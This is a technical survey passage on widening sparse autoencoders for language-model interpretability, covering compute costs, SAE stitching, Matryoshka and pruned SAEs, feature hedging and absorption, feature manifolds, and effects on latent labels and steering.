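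Training the narrow SAE to convergence before growing it is less attractive. At the rate Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small, the compute needed for convergence grows roughly as $m^{1.6}$, so an SAE of half the width costs

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1.6} \approx 33\%$$

as much as the wide one. Growing it saves compute only if the wide stage needs less than 67% of the tokens that a random start would need. If the narrow SAE already exists, or someone needs it anyway, any reduction in the wide stage is a saving.

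No published experiment seems to test whether these compute savings are real. Koriagin and colleagues gave all their methods the same number of tokens and did not train a wider SAE from scratch, and Chanin and colleagues compared each widened SAE with one that stayed narrow. A direct test would compare an SAE doubled to full width halfway through training with a full-width SAE trained from random weights on 75% of the tokens, which would take the same compute. Both should have the same L0.

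An SAE trained from scratch could be hard to beat, since Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov halved their longest training runs on Llama-3.1 8B and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. Growing a wide SAE from a narrow one can help most at large widths, where short runs lose more explained variance.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Whether a narrow dictionary is a good start also depends on how SAE dictionaries of different widths are related. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using a method they call *SAE stitching*. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE trained separately on the same layer, and measure the change in reconstruction error.

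If adding the latent to the smaller SAE lowers the error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had and is called a *reconstruction latent*. For example, if the smaller SAE reconstructs $(1, 0)$ perfectly, adding a second latent that also writes $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 0)$. A reconstruction latent can still be useful if it replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

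Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues looked for a quick way to separate the two kinds of latents. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, while those above 0.7 with at least one tended to raise it. They tested this on layer 8, using eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, each trained on 300 million tokens.

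The cut-off of 0.7 does not suit every SAE. The study used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where 0.7 would count many duplicates as new information. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a 2024 workshop version of the study, also found both kinds of latent in Pythia-410M.

One novel latent in the 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

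Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, and the other 879 resembled at least one of its 768 latents. If nearly all the old latents have a counterpart in the larger SAE, then most of the 768 added latents represent new directions, and only about 110 are additional versions of old ones. Copies of old latents would then be a poor starting point for most of the added latents.

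Some of this novelty may come from different random starts rather than from the difference in width. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data, shared only some of their latents. Stitching latents between SAEs of equal width would show how many look novel only because of the random start.

Leask and colleagues could move step by step from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Both steps lowered reconstruction error on average, but adding latents raised L0 while swapping them lowered it. This stitching does not save training compute, because the larger SAE must already exist.

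The swaps also show why a dictionary grown around frozen latents may differ from one trained at full width. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that each combined several of the smaller SAE's latents. For example, a narrow SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes. A wider one might instead have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, because it can then represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. An SAE with the six original latents frozen could add the combinations but could not remove those six.

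To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The small SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions, which suggests that a narrower set of directions can reproduce much of a wide dictionary but far from all of it.

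### Several widths from one run

Researchers who want several widths do not have to grow an SAE in stages. A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains them all at once. For a set of widths $W$, its reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{w \in W} \left\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c} - \sum_{i=1}^{w} f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \right\|_2^2.$$

With widths of 16, 32 and 64, for example, the first 16 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first 32 must reconstruct it better, and all 64 better still. Latents that are useful at every width therefore tend to come first. Weighting the widths differently in the sum changes how general and specific features are divided among the latents.

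In Peter and Søgaard (2025), *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, the widths are 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. The SAE computes all its latents' scores once and uses them for every width, so most of the work is no greater than for the widest SAE alone. Each step takes about 1.25 times as long. Compared with three separate runs on the same number of tokens, the cost is

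$$1.25 \times \frac{65{,}536}{16{,}384 + 32{,}768 + 65{,}536} \approx 71\%.$$

A Matryoshka SAE would save less compute if each separate SAE trained only until it converged, because the narrower ones would need fewer tokens. With compute growing as $m^{1.6}$, the three separate runs together would use 1.44 times as much compute as the widest alone, and a Matryoshka SAE would use about 87% as much as the three runs. For someone who needs only the widest SAE, a Matryoshka SAE takes 25% more compute than training that one alone.

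Training one wide SAE in the usual way and discarding latents to get narrower ones takes even less compute. Peter and Søgaard rank the latents by their average squared value, keep the highest-ranked ones up to the smaller width, and reduce $K$ in proportion. This works because a small share of latents accounts for most of the activity. Pruning needs no further training, so producing all three widths takes 57% as much compute as training each separately. It also works on existing SAEs.

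The comparison used the second layer of Gemma 2 2B and TopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. At the smaller widths, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations better than pruned ones and did less damage to Gemma's predictions. At full width they were about as good as an ordinary SAE. But their latents were somewhat less interpretable than those of an ordinary SAE, and pruning doesn't change the latents it keeps. A language model given written descriptions of the Matryoshka latents was less accurate at predicting when they would activate, although it did better on the innermost group than on the rest.

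Pruning worked best when it removed only half the latents. The best 16,384 latents of the widest SAE reconstructed activations better than an SAE trained with 16,384 latents, but the best 16,384 of the 32,768-latent SAE did better still. Peter and Søgaard think this is because wider SAEs split a feature among more latents, so each latent matters less.

These results favour training a wide SAE first when several widths are needed. However, they come from short runs on one early layer, and longer runs might change how the methods compare. Pruning also doesn't help anyone who lacks the compute to train a wide SAE.

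### Evidence from widening language models

Researchers have tested growth much more thoroughly on language models than on SAEs. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) widened GPT-2-style models to up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their method multiplies the inherited weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds random noise to all the weights. This changes the model's output, but the widened models usually ended with a lower loss than models widened by an older method designed to preserve the output.

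Doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice. The advantage over training from scratch was clearest at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and it shrank as models grew by larger factors or trained for longer. The main comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model, so it mostly applies to someone who already has one.

In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) widened models halfway through training, the schedule used for the 75% estimate for SAEs. Most of their tests used a 2.5-billion-parameter language model, which they widened after 100 billion of its 200 billion training tokens. Doubling the width this way reduced training compute by up to 35% compared with training the wide model from the start.

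Plain copying was a problem there too, because copied units received identical gradients and so stayed identical to each other. Yu and colleagues fixed this by clearing the optimizer's memory of past gradients for the new weights and temporarily giving them a higher learning rate. They also found that the starting weights that caused the smallest immediate jump in loss often led to a worse final loss. Weights scaled to keep the typical size of activations unchanged started with a higher loss but reached a lower final loss.

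Both studies suggest that giving new units room to learn matters more than an exact match at the moment of growth, and both support growing by a factor of two. SAEs differ from language models because researchers use an SAE's individual latents as well as its output. A language model can rearrange its hidden units freely as long as its predictions improve, but if an SAE rearranges its latents, the meanings people have already assigned to them no longer hold.

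Shrinking and adding noise could be especially harmful. Suppose a decoder direction has length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and we shrink it to 0.4 and add noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each entry. The noise vector has a length of about 1, so the cosine between the old and new directions falls to

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.37.$$

The result would no longer count as the same latent under the cut-off that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. Adding noise only to the new latents would avoid this.

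SAEs also differ in sparsity, because most units in these language models learn from nearly every token, while an SAE latent learns only when it is active or the auxiliary loss selects it. A new latent for a rare feature may therefore need far more text than the average loss suggests. Training budgets differ too. The SAEs that Ghilardi and colleagues trained from scratch on Pythia-160M used about 106 tokens per weight, well beyond the range where widening helped language models most.

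## What added latents do to the old ones

Widening an SAE can improve or degrade its existing latents. A narrow SAE mixes features it has no room for into its existing latents, and adding latents lets training separate those features. But the new latents can also take over cases an old latent used to cover, so the old latent stops activating on them. Both effects lower the training loss, as an example with two features can show.

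### How a narrow SAE mixes features

A simple example has two perpendicular features of length 1. The activation is $(1, 0)$ on the 30% of tokens where feature 1 occurs alone, $(1, 1)$ on the 10% where both features occur, and zero on the rest. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, just as the word "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S".

Suppose the SAE has a single latent, no bias and no offset, and uses the same unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ as encoder weights and decoder direction (a *tied* latent). It reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ as $(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$, so its average squared error is

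$$0.5 - \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{M}\, \mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{M} = 0.3 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here 0.5 is the average squared length of the activations. The error is smallest when $\mathbf{v}$ is the top eigenvector of $\mathbf{M}$, the direction that $\mathbf{M}$ stretches most. Its eigenvalue is $(0.5 + \sqrt{0.13})/2 \approx 0.430$, and the first row of $\mathbf{M}$ then gives

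$$\frac{v_2}{v_1} = \frac{0.430 - 0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.30.$$

The best latent is therefore $(0.96, 0.29)$, which mixes in feature 2 at 30% of feature 1's weight. Its error is 0.070, compared with 0.1 for a latent that represents feature 1 exactly.

Chanin and colleagues named this *feature hedging* and found the same kind of minimum by plotting the loss for every mixture of the two features. An L1 penalty hardly moves the minimum, because feature 2 occurs only on tokens where the latent is already active. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the features occur together on 30% of tokens and feature 1 occurs alone on 10%, feature 2's weight rises to 85% of feature 1's.

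Hedging can occur between correlated features even when neither implies the other. When Chanin and colleagues made feature 2 less likely in the presence of feature 1, the SAE's single latent learned a negative amount of feature 2. When they made feature 2 more likely but let it also occur alone, the latent mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. With independent features, the latent contained no feature 2, but the SAE's offset included it at a strength of 0.2, the probability that it occurs. SAEs with two latents recovered both features in the two correlated cases, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

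### What freezing preserves

Suppose a second latent is added while the first stays frozen at $(0.96, 0.29)$. The frozen latent leaves an error of $(0.08, -0.28)$ on tokens with only feature 1 and $(-0.19, 0.64)$ on tokens with both features. These errors point in opposite directions, and a latent's value can't be negative, so one new latent can remove only one of them. Removing the error on tokens with both features lowers the average error more, so the new latent points along $(-0.29, 0.96)$, and tokens with only feature 1 keep their error. The new latent also mixes the two features, because it needs a negative amount of feature 1 to cancel the frozen latent's overestimate of that feature on tokens with both.

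If both latents can train, they can settle on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and reconstruct every token exactly. The table compares these outcomes, with decoder directions of length 1, and adds one more that also reconstructs everything:

| | Old latent, encoder | Old latent, decoder | New latent, encoder | New latent, decoder | Average squared error | Average sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
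| One latent | (0.96, 0.29) | (0.96, 0.29) | – | – | 0.070 | 0.41 |
| Two, old one frozen | (0.96, 0.29) | (0.96, 0.29) | (−0.29, 0.96) | (−0.29, 0.96) | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Two, both clean | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two, with absorption | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.44 |

An L1 penalty is proportional to the last column, so it is lower for the bottom row than for the clean solution. Retraining can replace hedging with absorption.

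### Measuring hedging in language models

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues compared the SAEs they had widened by 64 latents with the unwidened controls. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part, changing the old latent along the new latent's direction.

Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between old latent $i$'s decoder direction in the widened SAE and in the control, with every direction scaled to length 1. For $m$ old latents, the *hedging degree* is

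$$h = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \|\mathbf{P}_{\text{new}}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| - \|\mathbf{P}_{\text{rand}}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{P}_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions and $\mathbf{P}_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The subtraction removes the overlap we would expect by chance. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about $\sqrt{64/2304} = 1/6$ of a vector's length. If the old latent in the example moved from $(0.96, 0.29)$ to $(1, 0)$ and a new latent represented feature 2, the new directions would capture about 0.29 of the change and random ones about 0.05. That latent would add 0.24 to the sum.

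The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Chanin and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging degree fell as width grew. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, and it did not reach zero at 65,536. Layer and L0 affected it much less than width did. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing features that sometimes occur apart.

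Hedging degree may fall with width partly because it is averaged over the old latents, whose number grows while the number of new ones stays at 64. Suppose that each new latent changes ten old ones by 0.2 at every width. The average change is then 0.016 at a width of 8,192 but only 0.002 at 65,536. A low hedging degree therefore doesn't mean that doubling a wide dictionary would leave the old latents unchanged.

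In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The new latent responded to references to CSS, the code that sets a web page's appearance. Of the old latents, number 3094 lost the most of this new direction. It responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS and other files. A description of latent 3094 based on its strongest examples would have mentioned "rel", but its direction had also contained some CSS. The researchers picked latent 3094 because it changed the most, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common such cases are.

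This problem can't be detected from reconstruction scores. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data generated from 16,384 known features. When they made the features more correlated, the SAEs explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting the features. Someone who grows the narrow SAE with the lowest FVU could therefore be starting from latents that are more mixed.

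### Holes in general latents

Wider dictionaries also tend to divide a general feature among several specific latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. This can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover the general feature. Splitting can also help, for example when a single latent for all senses of "bank" splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

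Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems intact. In the bottom row of the table, the old latent's decoder direction is still exactly feature 1, but its encoder subtracts feature 2. On tokens with both features, its score is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$ and it stays off. The new latent's encoder detects only feature 2, but its decoder writes both features. Hedging, by contrast, puts the same mixture into the encoder and decoder of a single latent.

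Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues show that training can reach this state gradually. Call the features $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$, and let the degree of absorption $a$ run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1 - a\,\mathbf{g}_2, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1, \quad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{g}_2, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{g}_2 + a\,\mathbf{g}_1.$$

On a token with both features, the latents have values $1 - a$ and 1, and their outputs add up to $(1-a)\,\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2 + a\,\mathbf{g}_1 = \mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $a$, while the average sum of the latent values is

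$$0.1\,(2 - a) + 0.3,$$

which falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.4. If the decoder direction must have length 1, the new latent needs a larger value and the sum falls only to the 0.44 in the table, but it still falls all the way. Reconstruction error never pushes back. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". The old latent for "starts with S" becomes a latent for "starts with S, but isn't *short*".

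A Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B contains an example of this. Latent 6510 responds to most tokens that start with S, but not to "short", which activates latent 1085 instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that removing latent 1085 strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but that removing it had no significant effect once they had taken out its "starts with S" component.

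They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is silent. If the strength of the general feature varies, the latent may still activate weakly. In one artificial example, its value dropped from 1.00 to 0.22. The SAEs they compared were trained separately at each width, so the results don't show how many old latents become affected by absorption when a particular SAE grows.

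Freezing protects old latents from new holes in some designs. A frozen ReLU or JumpReLU latent activates on exactly the same tokens as before, regardless of which latents are added. A frozen TopK latent can still stop activating on some tokens, because a new latent for "short" can push the "starts with S" latent out of the top $K$.

### Trading one fault for the other

Matryoshka training favours keeping a general latent active. In the example, suppose the first latent also serves as an inner dictionary that must reconstruct the activation alone. With the absorbed encoder, it outputs nothing on tokens with both features, and the inner error is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. A clean latent has an inner error of 0.1, so the inner loss penalises absorption. The hedged latent has an even lower inner error of 0.07, because the inner dictionary is a narrow SAE and hedging reduces a narrow SAE's reconstruction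 error.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent on average to represent a first letter, and the ordinary SAE used three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and, with five nested widths, took about 50% longer to train.

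They also followed one latent across widths in a small model that writes children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, it responded to words such as "she" and "girl" and to female names. Its counterpart in a separate SAE with 1,000 latents no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that still responded to them.

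Because hedging and absorption push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel. Their *balance Matryoshka SAE* gives each width $w$ its own weight in the loss:

$$\sum_{w \in W} \beta_w\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_w\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_w$ is the reconstruction from the first $w$ latents. Equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE, and a weight of zero on everything except the full width gives an ordinary one. In an artificial case with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. This test began from the correct solution, so it shows that training stays near that solution, not that it would find it.

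No single weight worked for all the specific features when their frequencies differed. Chanin and colleagues gave three specific features probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 of occurring when the general feature was present. At the best weight they found, 0.17, the general latent still mixed in a little of the most common specific feature and partly switched off for the rarest.

For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used widths of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step down in width. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest width are about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Over ten seeds per setting, a multiplier near 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures: how well single latents detect a concept, how much features split, and whether removing one concept's latents leaves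 other concepts intact. Absorption also stayed low. Higher multipliers did better on a test that removes a misleading cue, such as gender from a classifier for professions. This test is supposed to measure much the same thing as the third measure, and they could not fully explain the difference.

Matryoshka SAEs may be worth using despite their extra hedging, even without balancing. On the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where every SAE was much too narrow, standard Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents. They scored up to about 0.88 on F1, which combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of its feature's occurrences that it detects. Simple classifiers trained on labeled data scored 0.974 on the most common features, so the SAEs still had plenty of room to improve.

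The same loss could be useful for growing an SAE. If the old latents form an inner dictionary, they must keep reconstructing activations on their own, which discourages holes. With a weight of zero on this inner loss, training would be ordinary retraining. A very large weight would keep well-trained old latents near their old positions and preserve their hedging, much as freezing does. An intermediate weight might correct some hedging without causing much absorption. No one appears to have published a test of this.

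### Extra latents for features already covered

Some of the added latents may not represent new features. So far we have treated each feature as a single direction, but some properties seem to lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a *feature manifold*. For example, the days of the week form a loop in some language models' activations. An SAE can cover the loop with a few latents, or it can use many latents that are each active on a short stretch, which is called *tiling*.

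In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when tiling manifolds would use up a wide dictionary. They trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose into the dozens. An added latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most, which may mean refining a common manifold slightly rather than representing a rare feature for the first time.

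Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+r)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to $n^{-t}$. If $t$ is greater than $r$, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width $m$. If $t$ is smaller, the number grows only as

$$m^{(1+t)/(1+r)}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $t = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the width yields about 62% more features instead of 100% more. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

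Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but most of their evidence suggests they don't. The gradual improvement appeared when every point on the artificial manifold had the same strength. When strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many nearly parallel decoder directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in Gemma Scope SAEs.

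Their estimate of $r$ is less convincing. Between the 100th and 10,000th most active latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs, frequency fell roughly as rank to the power $-0.57$ in one and $-0.74$ in the other. They take this to mean that $r$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+r)$, so these slopes would make $r$ negative, which is the harmless case. They do warn that latent frequencies may be a poor guide to feature frequencies.

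Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs cover manifolds with a mixture of latents, some active along the whole manifold and others on only part of it. They call this *dilution*. It makes single latents harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that SAEs neglect rare features. If a narrow SAE has one latent for the middle of the week, a wider one might narrow it to Wednesdays, and the latent's old description would then be too broad.

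### Old descriptions and steering directions

Widening affects two uses of latents differently. People detect a feature by reading a latent's value, which depends on the encoder. They also *steer* the model, or change what it does, by adding or removing a latent's decoder direction.

Suppose the old latent in the example is labelled "starts with S", and feature 2 represents the word "short". Before widening, steering with this latent also adds 0.3 units of "short" for every unit of "starts with S". Freezing the latent preserves both the label and this fault. If retraining it leads to the clean solution, the label fits better. If retraining leads to absorption, steering with the latent improves but detection gets worse, because the latent misses a quarter of the tokens that start with S.

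The new latent for "short", by contrast, detects the word reliably, but subtracting its direction to erase "short" would also erase the information that the word starts with S.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering along a manifold is also difficult, because a single latent's direction may fit only one stretch of the curve, and adding more of it then pushes the activation off the curve. When they moved activations in Llama-3.1 8B smoothly from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly too. Narrower latents in a wider dictionary could make single-latent steering less reliable even if every latent's description is accurate.

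Comparing decoder directions is not enough to check whether an old label still applies. In the absorption example, the old latent's direction after retraining has a cosine of 1 with feature 1 and 0.96 with its own earlier direction, yet the latent has stopped activating on a quarter of its tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as specific latents that share the general latent's direction but each activate on only some of its tokens, so a cosine would count every one as a perfect match. A better check is to run the old and new SAEs on the same text and compare where each latent activates, using an unwidened control to separate the effect of the new latents from that of extra training.

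Freezing suits someone who has thousands of descriptions in use and needs their meaning to stay fixed, for example to compare results over time. Retraining suits someone who wants the best wide dictionary and is able to recheck the old descriptions. A saved copy of the narrow SAE would still give the old readings and steering directions. Chanin and colleagues measured how far directions moved, but not how often descriptions stopped being true, so the number that would need rewriting after a doubling is unknown.
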